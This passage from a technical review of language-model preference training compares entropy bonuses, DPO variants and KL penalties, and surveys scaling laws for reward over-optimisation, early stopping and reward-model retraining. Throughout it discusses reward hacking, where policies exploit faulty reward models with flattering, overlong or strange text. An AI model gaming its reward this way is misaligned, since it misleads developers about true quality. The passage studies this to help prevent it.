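| 10 | 0.9 | 80% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that matching the population is often desirable, for example when people disagree about the best way to reduce income inequality. But raters also make mistakes. They disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and much of this disagreement is probably noise. Favouring the majority filters out some of those mistakes. In the experiments, quality began to fall at high values of g, and the researchers recommend a setting between ordinary DPO and an exact match to the population.

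Even g = 2 implies a τ of 0.1, which is at least ten times the weights common in reinforcement learning. In theory, such a bonus should produce a lot of nonsense, because the optimal policy uses the square root of the reference model's probabilities. But Slocum and colleagues report that most of the text remained intelligible even at g = 11. A likely reason is that DPO-style training adjusts the policy only on responses in the dataset, so a short run stays far from the optimum.

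#### How it differs from sampling temperature

Developers can get more varied text from a trained model by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution separately. Raising g instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the best response remains the most likely one.

Suppose a model starts with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. After A, it continues with X 70% of the time and with each of 30 rare alternatives 1% of the time. After B, only one continuation is possible. AX is therefore the most likely response, at 49%, followed by B at 30%. Sampling each step at a temperature of 2 puts B ahead, at 40% to 13%. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole responses keeps AX ahead, at 19% to 15%, but gives two-thirds of the probability to the 30 rare alternatives, so preserving the order of responses is not enough to prevent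 bad ones.

Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures, and SPL balanced quality and variety better than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. Developers often combine a high temperature with a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and SPL beat every such combination in six of the nine pairings. One of the quality measures was a reward model trained on the same dataset, so it may share that dataset's biases.

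#### Where more variety helps

In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on math problems with up to 128 attempts each. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128.

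The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains why the benefit is confined to hard problems. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Raising the single-attempt success rate p from 0.5% to 1% increases the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 47% to 72%. On an easy problem, lowering p from 60% to 50% makes no visible difference over 128 attempts, but it reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points for a user who asks once.

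Omura and colleagues started from a similar Mistral model and also trained on UltraFeedback, but most of their gains came from reducing entropy. GSM8K is the grade-school mathematics test, HumanEval tests programming, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| g | Entropy compared with DPO | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
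|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | – | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 8% lower | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 16% lower | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 26% lower | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

The gains are small, and the one on GSM8K is within the variation between runs. Raising g to 1.2 increased entropy by 30%, so the setting controls variety in both directions. More entropy improved results only on HumanEval, with g = 1.1 and more than 100 attempts per problem. Omura and colleagues suggest that varied attempts are more useful in programming than in arithmetic because programming problems have many valid solutions.

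Their results match those of Slocum and colleagues more closely than the two studies' opposite aims suggest. In both studies, a sharper policy was better for a single answer, and a broader one helped only on difficult tasks with many attempts.

Omura and colleagues also found that on MMLU-Pro, a model trained with a lower g could produce more varied answers than a DPO model with the same score, because raising the sampling temperature hurt its performance less. A model's entropy at the end of training therefore only partly predicts how varied its answers will be for users. A developer who knows the sampling temperature in advance can choose g to suit it. To save compute, Omura and colleagues suggest training once with DPO and lowering g only if lowering the temperature improves the results.

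### A KL penalty that depends on entropy

Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, kept the separate reward model and PPO, and made the KL penalty stronger when entropy is low. There is no penalty while the estimated KL divergence is below a limit. Above it, the penalty is

λ × (KL − limit)² × max(0.5, 2.0 / (H + 0.1))

where λ is a fixed weight and H is the policy's entropy, apparently in nats per token. The last factor is 0.95 at an entropy of 2.0 and 3.3 at an entropy of 0.5, so the same excess divergence costs about three and a half times as much when the policy has narrowed. If the policy narrows without exceeding the KL limit, this mechanism does nothing.

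The limit also changes, loosening when the reward rises faster than a target rate and tightening when progress stalls. This is questionable with a learned reward, because a sudden rise may mean that the policy has found a flaw in the reward model.

Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HH-RLHF prompts for 2,000 steps, once with SAFE and once with PPO. Reward averaged 0.725 over the run with SAFE and 0.689 with PPO, but the two finished almost level, at 0.729 and 0.726. SAFE's advantage was clearer in stability, as its reward never dropped by more than 20%, while PPO's did so twice.

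This result is hard to attribute to the entropy term because SAFE also uses two value networks instead of one and keeps an ordinary fixed entropy bonus, and Maity did not test the parts separately. An earlier version with the two networks and a simpler KL penalty had a lower average reward than PPO and the same number of crashes, so at least one of the later additions probably helped. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing rewards at individual training steps, which are not independent, so they are weak evidence that a repeat run would turn out the same way. The paper also reports two different averages for SAFE's KL divergence, 0.173 and −0.053.

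### Is entropy the right target?

All these methods are based on the idea that keeping more entropy is useful, or at least that entropy is worth controlling. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested this by training two sizes of Qwen2.5 on verifiable rewards with six methods. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy but the highest average accuracy on five mathematics tests, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored 23.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov scored highest, at 35.7%. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set.

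Clip-Cov also produced the worst failure. In the 7-billion-parameter run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and did not recover, though the paper's results table gives 72.8% for the checkpoint before the fall. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. Once nearly every response failed, the rewards no longer differed, so most updates carried no signal for learning. Clip-Cov's own mechanism also rarely acted in that period. The run used only one random seed, so it can't establish how often such a failure happens.

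Total entropy is ambiguous because it mixes variety among good responses with variety among bad ones. When a checker marks each response right or wrong, Yu and colleagues show that the entropy per response splits exactly:

total entropy = entropy of the outcome + p × (entropy among correct responses) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong responses)

where p is the probability of a correct response. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 10 nats and wrong ones 30 nats, and training raises p from 50% to 90% without changing either. Total entropy falls from 20.7 to 12.3 nats per response. The model has lost 40% of its entropy and none of its variety among correct answers.

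Measurements support the assumption that wrong responses are more random. Entropy per token was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones for all 12 trained models. When Yu and colleagues compared responses to the same questions, however, the difference was within the margin of error for the two GTPO models.

They also grouped correct solutions by strategy and estimated how many strategies each model kept. GTPO kept the fewest and solved the fewest problems when allowed 64 attempts, a drawback of its near-zero entropy that single-attempt accuracy did not show. Methods that kept more strategies generally solved more problems in 64 attempts, but this comparison includes only six models of one size and five of the other.

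*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern within training runs that used verifiable rewards. Higher entropy correlated with better instruction following (a rank correlation of 0.63) and more strongly with worse programming (−0.89), but it had almost no correlation with scores on most of the mathematics tests. The models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming result may reflect skills that improved while entropy happened to fall.

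Petrenko and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about entropy. They argue that its level throughout training matters more than its final value, and found that accuracy rose with the total entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint. Some of that correlation is automatic, because accumulated entropy can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually grows too. Their comparison between runs is better evidence. On AppWorld, methods whose entropy collapsed early ended with clearly lower scores. The pattern was weaker in mathematics, which Yu and colleagues studied. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 had already been trained heavily on such problems, so less exploration was needed.

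Preference training has no automatic check for whether a response is right, but human ratings could serve a similar purpose. A developer could sample several responses to each prompt, keep those that people find acceptable, and count the different ideas that remain. Unlike entropy, that count would not rise when the model produces nonsense or reworded copies.

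## Does keeping entropy high also prevent over-optimisation?

A policy can keep most of its entropy and still exploit a faulty reward, as the policy that wrote only gushing birthday greetings did. An entropy bonus might help, though, because it limits how strongly the policy favours higher-scoring responses. If the reward model wrongly scores one response δ points above an equally good one, the optimal policy makes the overrated response e^(δ/τ) times as likely as the other. An error of half a point makes it about 150 times as likely at τ = 0.1, but only 1.6 times as likely at τ = 1.

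The table gives the true quality of the optimal policy when it can choose only among the eight greetings. The faulty reward model scores the gushing greetings one point higher than the plain ones, while the accurate model scores them five points lower.

| τ | True quality with the faulty reward model | True quality with the accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
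| 10 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

A larger bonus reduces the damage from the faulty reward model, but quality never rises above its pre-training value of 5.5. At τ = 10 the policy also learns much less from the accurate reward model, because the bonus weakens its response to both real differences and errors.

### What the robustness theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a version of this idea in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. "Maximum entropy RL" means training on reward plus an entropy bonus. In their proof, an opponent sees the policy and then replaces the training reward with the worst alternative from a permitted set. Apart from a constant, the policy's average reward under that alternative equals its average training reward plus its entropy. Training with the bonus therefore also trains the policy to do well under the worst permitted reward.

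To apply this to a language model answering one prompt, let δ be the amount by which the reward model overscores a response (negative if it underscores it). With a bonus of weight τ, the theorem covers errors that satisfy

sum of e^(δ/τ) over all possible responses ≤ B

where B is a fixed budget. An accurately scored response uses one unit of the budget. A response overscored by half a point uses 1.6 units at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 0.1. In plain terms, the reward model can underscore responses by any amount, but it can't overscore many of them by much more than τ. For errors within the budget,

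average true reward ≥ average proxy reward + τ × (H − ln B)

where H is in nats per response. Larger bonuses cover larger errors, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection needs a fairly large entropy weight.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) also links regularisation to robustness, showing that regularising a policy is equivalent to allowing for uncertainty about the reward. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a training reward for which the entropy bonus produces the best hedge against uncertainty over that set. Developers can't use this as a shortcut, because finding that training reward requires solving the hedging problem first.

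The experimental evidence that an entropy bonus protects against reward errors is weaker than it looks. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies on four simulated control tasks and evaluated them on the worst-case reward. Training with the bonus succeeded and ordinary training did not. The worst-case reward for an action is its training reward minus the logarithm of its probability. Averaged over actions, this equals reward plus entropy, which is what training with the bonus maximises.

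The budget is also too small. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*) point out that, without the extra constant, the theorem protects only against *increases* in reward. This corresponds to B = 1, which leaves no room for even two accurately scored responses. B must be at least N, the number of possible responses, to allow for the possibility that the reward model is right. Brekelmans and colleagues achieve this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty against a uniform reference policy, which has the same optimum.

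For a language model, N is enormous. For 53-token summaries and a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is about 573 nats. If the policy's entropy is 50 nats per response and τ is 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward is no more than 26 points below the proxy reward. Rewards usually vary by a few points, so this bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

A KL penalty against a real reference model gives a more useful guarantee. If δ is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward for a response, and e^(δ/β) averages at most 1 over the reference model's responses, then the true reward can fall short of the proxy by at most β times the KL divergence. At β = 0.05 and a divergence of 20 nats per response, the shortfall is at most one point.

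### The direct test on summaries

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in preference training. They trained open Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using RLOO and a learned reward model. They measured quality by having GPT-4o-mini compare each model's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. The first experiments used models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, and a revised version of the paper added one with 6.9 billion.

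They tried six bonus weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and several learning rates, which control the size of each update. The KL runs used a weight of 0.05.

| Model | Bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised at every weight | Stable at 10⁻⁷, and better than the supervised baseline | Stable when well tuned |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised quickly | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat the baseline | Stable |
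| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

The 1B model did about as well with a bonus weight of zero, so its good results are not evidence that the bonus helps. The smaller updates seem to have kept its training stable. For the 2.8B model, training was unstable even with updates 20 times smaller than those in the KL runs.

The evaluation used each model's most likely token at every step, so the summaries generated this way had become worse, and the failures were not just a few bad random samples.

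In the 1B experiments, the entropy term fell during stable runs and rose during over-optimised ones. This could mean that the bonus caused the over-optimisation, or that a policy becomes less certain once it starts writing strange text. The researchers describe the link as correlational.

They also measured the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. It stayed bounded with the KL penalty, even in runs that eventually over-optimised because the penalty was too weak. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing. Tighter clipping did not solve this. The 2.8B model still over-optimised when clipping limited probability ratios to within 0.0001 of 1, instead of the usual 0.2.

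These experiments compare the bonus alone with the KL penalty alone, so they do not show the effect of using both. They also cover only one task and one family of fairly old, small models, with a single run for each setting. The 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, which is odd and may be chance. The researchers tried to extend the test to Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers but gave up when their DPO baseline failed to beat supervised fine-tuning. No other team appears to have published a replication.

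### Rewarding low entropy instead

Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that the policy received more reward for responses to which it already assigned high probability. They did this partly because recent work had improved language models' reasoning by minimising entropy. They changed nothing else, so the experiment is a useful check on whether the entropy term contributed to the failures.

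For the 1B model it apparently did. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every run with the bonus had failed, penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 kept training stable. The model trained with a penalty of 0.05 won about as many comparisons as the one trained with the KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 restrained the policy too little, and penalties of 0.2 or more stalled its improvement.

No penalty weight produced a stable improvement in the 2.8B model. Weights below 0.05 stalled learning, while weights of 0.1 or more eventually led to over-optimisation. This reverses the order seen in the 1B model and is hard to explain, since a weaker penalty should restrain the policy less.

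The results may be mixed because the penalty favours responses that are already likely under the current policy. At the start of training the policy is the same as the reference model, so its likely responses are ordinary text and the penalty acts as a substitute for a KL penalty. If undesirable responses later become likely, the penalty reinforces them. Penalising entropy also encourages policy collapse, so even the successful 1B runs may have avoided over-optimisation at the risk of more collapse.

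### Why the bonus failed where the KL penalty worked

The theorem and the experiments are compatible. The theorem weights every possible token string equally, and nearly all of those strings are nonsense. Whether the errors stay within the budget therefore depends almost entirely on how the reward model scores text that people never compared.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less reliable a reward model is on unusual text. They collected responses written during RLHF and called a response "unsupported" if it contained any token that their model of the reward training data ruled out at that point. They then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model preferred the same one as a gold reward model. The two reward models agreed on 75.91% of pairs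 with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, against 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

An entropy bonus adds to this problem because it pays more for responses that the policy finds surprising. Suppose the policy can write two 30-token summaries:

- An ordinary one, in which the policy and the reference model both give each token a probability of 0.5.
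- A strange one, in which the policy gives each token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.02.

A length-normalised bonus of weight 0.1 adds 0.07 to the ordinary summary's reward and 0.16 to the strange one's. A KL penalty of weight 0.05 subtracts nothing from the ordinary summary's reward and 3.5 from the strange one's. If the reward model overscores the strange summary by one point, the bonus adds a further 0.09 to its advantage, while the penalty more than cancels the error.

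The difference grows as training continues. As the policy moves further from the reference model, the KL penalty increases and pulls it back. The entropy bonus has no fixed starting point to pull the policy towards, and Çağatan and Akgün attribute the growing size of the updates in their runs to this.

Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus, but not the KL penalty, by response length. In a 50-token summary, their largest bonus weight of 0.5 therefore comes to only 0.01 per nat, a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus of the same weight, so the stable KL runs rewarded entropy more strongly than the failed runs did, and entropy alone can't explain the failures. A more likely cause is that the bonus, unlike the KL penalty, doesn't favour text that is probable under the reference model.

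For the same reason, the experiments did not test the large entropy weights the theorem requires. A much larger bonus might limit how much the policy exploits errors in the reward, but with a full vocabulary it would also spread more probability over nonsense.

The KL penalty also has a weakness. It offers little protection when the reward model overscores ordinary text, such as answers that are slightly too long or too flattering. In Brekelmans and colleagues' formula, an error counts in proportion to how often the reference model writes the response. With β = 0.05, overscoring a response by half a point uses only 2% of the budget if the reference model writes that response one time in a million, but 220 times the budget if it writes it one time in a hundred.

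### SimPO and training on a fixed dataset

The failure of the bonus is surprising because a popular preference method rests on the same objective. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, works like DPO but has no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün derive its core from maximum entropy RL. With a bonus alone, the reference model's term drops out of the formula behind SPL and H-DPO, which leaves

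x = τ ln P(A) − τ ln P(B)

where P is a response's probability under the policy, and a larger x means a higher predicted chance that people prefer A to B. SimPO then divides each log-probability by the length of the response and subtracts a fixed margin, so that the preferred response has to win by a certain amount. Çağatan and Akgün are clear that these two additions are practical fixes and do not follow from the derivation.

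SimPO performs well in practice, probably because it trains on a fixed set of responses. In online training, the policy can generate strange text that the reward model scores too highly, and training then makes such text more likely. SimPO only adjusts the probabilities of responses already in the dataset.

The fixed margin may also partly substitute for the reference model. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with DPO, the reference model's contribution to each comparison stayed within a fairly narrow range, so it acted much like a fixed margin.

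Training on a fixed dataset does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. On the TL;DR data, SimPO over-optimised the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every margin tested, although DPO works well at that rate. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. As in the online experiments, removing the reference model made small updates more important.

### Results in favour of entropy

Some studies are more encouraging. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, for example, found that an entropy bonus kept PPO stable in some configurations but had no clear advantage over a KL penalty.

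*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest apparent counterexample. They measured the drop in size between the numbers entering a language model's final layer and those leaving it, which they called energy loss. Energy loss rose during RLHF and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, lowers the reward when the policy's energy loss differs from the supervised model's on the same prompt.

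Miao and colleagues tested EPPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in dialogue and summarisation. Model quality fell late in training with plain PPO but not with EPPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama 3 model trained with EPPO won 68% of comparisons against plain PPO on general instructions and lost 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it won 51% and lost 20%. EPPO's lead over the KL penalty was much smaller with Mistral on prompts about harmful requests, where it won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

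The paper interprets EPPO as a form of entropy regularisation, based on a proof that, up to a threshold, higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on entropy. But keeping that limit high does not stop entropy from falling below it. EPPO also ties the policy to the supervised model, like a KL penalty but unlike a plain entropy bonus. Its success is therefore better evidence for staying close to a trusted model than for keeping entropy high.

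An entropy bonus can also cause problems when the reward is sound. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found that maximising entropy can make training fail on control tasks that need precise, nearly deterministic actions. The same could happen with language model responses where one exact word or number matters.

Other methods are designed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Dai and colleagues give the lowest possible value to tokens unsupported by the reward model's training data and leave other tokens' values unchanged. In their experiments, this prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with, and the policy could still move far from its starting point within text that the data supported.

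Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy have little effect on the objective. They found that reward models tend to be more accurate there, and their method won more comparisons judged by GPT. Ahmed and colleagues found that randomness can smooth the objective in simple control tasks. An entropy bonus might conceivably help in a similar way, but the Pythia results show no sign of this.

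## At what point does more training begin to hurt?

Early stopping limits how far the policy is optimized against a faulty reward model, but doesn't correct the reward model itself. To choose when to stop, a developer needs to know how true quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference model. Tracking this with human judgements would be very expensive, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a large reward model in place of human judges.

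### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that most later studies copy. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, producing 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

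They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats per response for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

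One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored well on both, so results for a single prompt are erratic. The pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts, where the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing.

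### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling they fitted

R(d) = d(a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner.

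The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is more provisional. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, but a version with ln(1 + d) that corrects this predicted results at larger distances much less accurately.

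Noise in the reward model can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high scores then selects for positive noise as much as for quality, so quality rises only one point for every two-point rise in the score, but it never falls.

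Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. They associate b mainly with this kind of error.

### The peak and the cost of missing it

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

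a − b ln d − b = 0

Solving for d gives the best distance,

d* = e^(a/b − 1)

At that point a − b ln d* equals b, so the peak height is b × d*. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, d* is e^1.5, or 4.48. The best KL divergence is therefore about 20 nats per response, and the gain in gold reward is 1.79.

To see what a miss costs, let the run stop at x times the best distance. Substituting x × d* into the curve and dividing by the height of the peak gives

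share of the best gain = x(1 − ln x)

Both constants cancel, so missing the peak by a given factor leaves the same share of the peak gain for every reward model that follows this curve. The corresponding share for best-of-n sampling is x(2 − x). Since KL divergence is d², doubling the divergence multiplies x by only 1.41.

| KL divergence at the stopping point | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the best gain, best-of-n |
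|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the best value | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| The best value | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Below zero |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer does not need to stop exactly there. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the gain, and stopping at double loses 8%. This difference between stopping early and stopping late grows farther from the peak. A run that stops far too early gains almost nothing, but one that continues beyond 7.4 times the best KL divergence leaves the policy worse than it was before training, and the curve keeps falling without limit as the divergence grows.

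The comparison changes when training is measured in steps. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. If such a run peaks at 1,000 steps, it has 61% of its peak gain at 2,000 steps and none at about 2,700. For a small miss, however, stopping late loses slightly less of the gain than stopping early. A run stopped at 500 steps has 85% of the peak gain, and one stopped at 1,500 has 89%. The argument for stopping early therefore applies mainly to developers who know the peak only to within a factor of two or more.

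### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimisation. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data fixed and found that, in reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as size increased. The best distance depends exponentially on a/b, so a small drop in b can increase it greatly. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the best KL divergence doubles from 20 to 41 nats per response, and the best gain rises by 25%.

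More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but a and b did not follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a law for the amount of data. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons can say something about at most 2M responses, and the best of N such draws is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K nats faces a similar limit of √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

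√(min(ln M, K))

and the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, √(ln M) accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a direct calculation of the KL-penalised optimum, without training a policy, so they do not give a KL limit for PPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise.

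Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from training. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the weight. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence.

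The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other PPO runs.

They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about generalising from one configuration. It measures reward gain against KL divergence across large sweeps of PPO and GRPO settings, but its main comparison uses only the runs with the highest gains and smooth learning curves.

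If early stopping and a KL penalty have similar effects, a developer who already uses one of them well should expect little extra gold reward from adding the other. In practice, developers usually set the penalty's weight before the run, but they can decide when to stop based on what happens during it.

### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

DPO over-optimises along a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

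Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In runs with a small β, the best result usually came within the first 25% of a single pass through the data. At the batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, and the first 150 were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. Only a few checkpoints were evaluated per run, so the true peak may have come earlier.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was more resistant to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas DPO's loss always falls a little further as the gap widens.

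Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did the quadratic form in d that they had used for best-of-n sampling. The two curves are similar near the peak but diverge well beyond it. At four times the best KL divergence, the reinforcement learning curve predicts that 61% of the gain remains, while the quadratic predicts that none does. A developer using DPO should therefore not rely on the 61% figure.

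*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the early peak with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a gold reward model as the judge. With a small β of 0.01, DPO and most of the variants tested performed best after training on 30–40% of the data and then declined.

A policy can be over-optimised even if it never generates responses during training, as Rafailov and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two comparisons: one person preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, relative to the reference model. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, a policy that gives each of them 50% minimises the loss. So does a policy that gives A and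 B the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on C, a response that nobody has judged. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so there are many such solutions, and some of them are bad.

For the same reason, the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response was closely related to win rate among models of the same size. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that even in theory, a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. This may be why stopping DPO after one pass through the data can help even without signs of ordinary overfitting.

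Nguyen and colleagues' remedy also behaves like early stopping. It weights each comparison in the loss by how likely its two responses are under the current policy, relative to the reference model. As the policy moves away from the responses in the dataset, these weights shrink and the updates get smaller. With β = 0.01, training settled at a d of about 5.5, or 30 nats per response, and the win rate did not fall. The developer needs no evaluation set to decide when to stop, but the method does not check whether quality has peaked.

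### Retraining the reward model

A peak belongs to a particular reward model, so a developer who reaches it can replace the reward model instead of stopping. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a and b stay the same and the run uses k successive reward models, each for an equal share of the distance, the gold reward increases by

b × d × ln k

In the example, using two reward models instead of one raises the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.0. The researchers expected the formula to fail when k is large, because it is unreliable over short distances.

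Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats per response. In later rounds, the researchers collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, and restarted the policy from its supervised checkpoint. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. But most methods improved little after the third round, so a and b evidently did not stay constant, and some over-optimisation remained.

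When Wolf and colleagues continued from the most recent policy instead of restarting, the policy did not recover from its earlier over-optimisation. They attribute this partly to lost entropy, which left the policy with little ability to change. A developer who trains past the peak may therefore be unable to repair the policy with a better reward model, which is a strong reason to keep earlier checkpoints.

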